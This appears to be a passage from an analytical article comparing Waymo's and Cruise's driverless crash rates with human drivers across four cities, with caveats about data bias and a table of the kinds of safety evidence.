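| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference, all crashes | Difference, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
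| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 81% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 77% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | No Waymo injury crashes |

Adjusting for city changes the combined figure little. The adjustment is worth checking because Waymo did most of its miles in Phoenix, while the human total is much larger in Los Angeles, and a difference like that can make a combined figure misleading. At each city's human crash rate, Waymo's mileage would have produced about 192 crashes. It had 64, which is 67% fewer.

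The small difference in San Francisco probably reflects incomplete police records more than driving. Waymo (2025) stopped displaying comparisons with police-reported crashes on its safety website, explaining that California's records miss many crashes that only damage property. The company has an obvious interest in dropping a less flattering measure, but its explanation is consistent with the injury data. Waymo's advantage in San Francisco is more than twice as large for injury crashes, which people are more likely to report. The injury figures have their own bias, because nearly half the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside who could be hurt.

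The researchers couldn't match the time of day or the speed limits of the roads, and they relied on Waymo for its mileage. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues note that doing better than this average does not by itself make a driverless fleet "safe", since a careful driver would do better too. Even so, these differences are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

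The evidence is much thinner for the kinds of crash that CAST analysts usually study. Waymo had one reportable crash with a pedestrian, which is compatible with anything from a 97% lower rate than humans to a 69% higher one. Bauranov counts two deaths in Waymo's first 200 million miles, or 1 per 100 million. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues put the 2024 US average at 1.2 in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. With two deaths, the 95% range for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.1 to 3.6, so nobody can yet tell from this whether its cars are less deadly than average.

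Waymo's result also does not carry over to other companies. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, point out that only one company publishes enough data for a rigorous comparison, which is why the rate calculation leaves out Cruise. A rough estimate for Cruise is still possible. The researchers judged 41 of its driverless crashes reportable, and the company said it had driven a little over five million miles without a driver. That is about eight reportable crashes per million miles, well above the human rate in all four cities. The mileage is approximate and Cruise drove mostly in a dense city, but the figure gives little support to the executives who cited the cars' overall record as a reason to keep them running.

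| Evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CAST analysis of one crash | How did control fail, and what would restore it? | How often the failure happens |
| Crash rates compared with human drivers | Does this fleet crash less per mile in similar places? | Why its remaining crashes happen, and dangerous driving that ends without a crash |
| Count of one hazard, such as illegal passes of school buses | Did a particular fix work? | Every other hazard |
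| Crash reports without mileage | Which crashes deserve a closer look? | Any rate |

The hazard count needs its own row because some hazards don't affect the crash rate. For example, a Waymo car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child adds nothing to that rate. When NHTSA began investigating this behaviour in 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency inferred partly from that mileage that similar incidents had probably already happened.

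A serious fault can also go unnoticed when the overall crash rate is good. At the worse end of Cruise's estimate for its pull-over fault, a fleet would have five dangerous collisions in 50 million miles. Adding five crashes to Waymo's 64 would reduce its advantage over human drivers from 68% to 66%, and readers couldn't tell from the new figure that the cars were dragging people.
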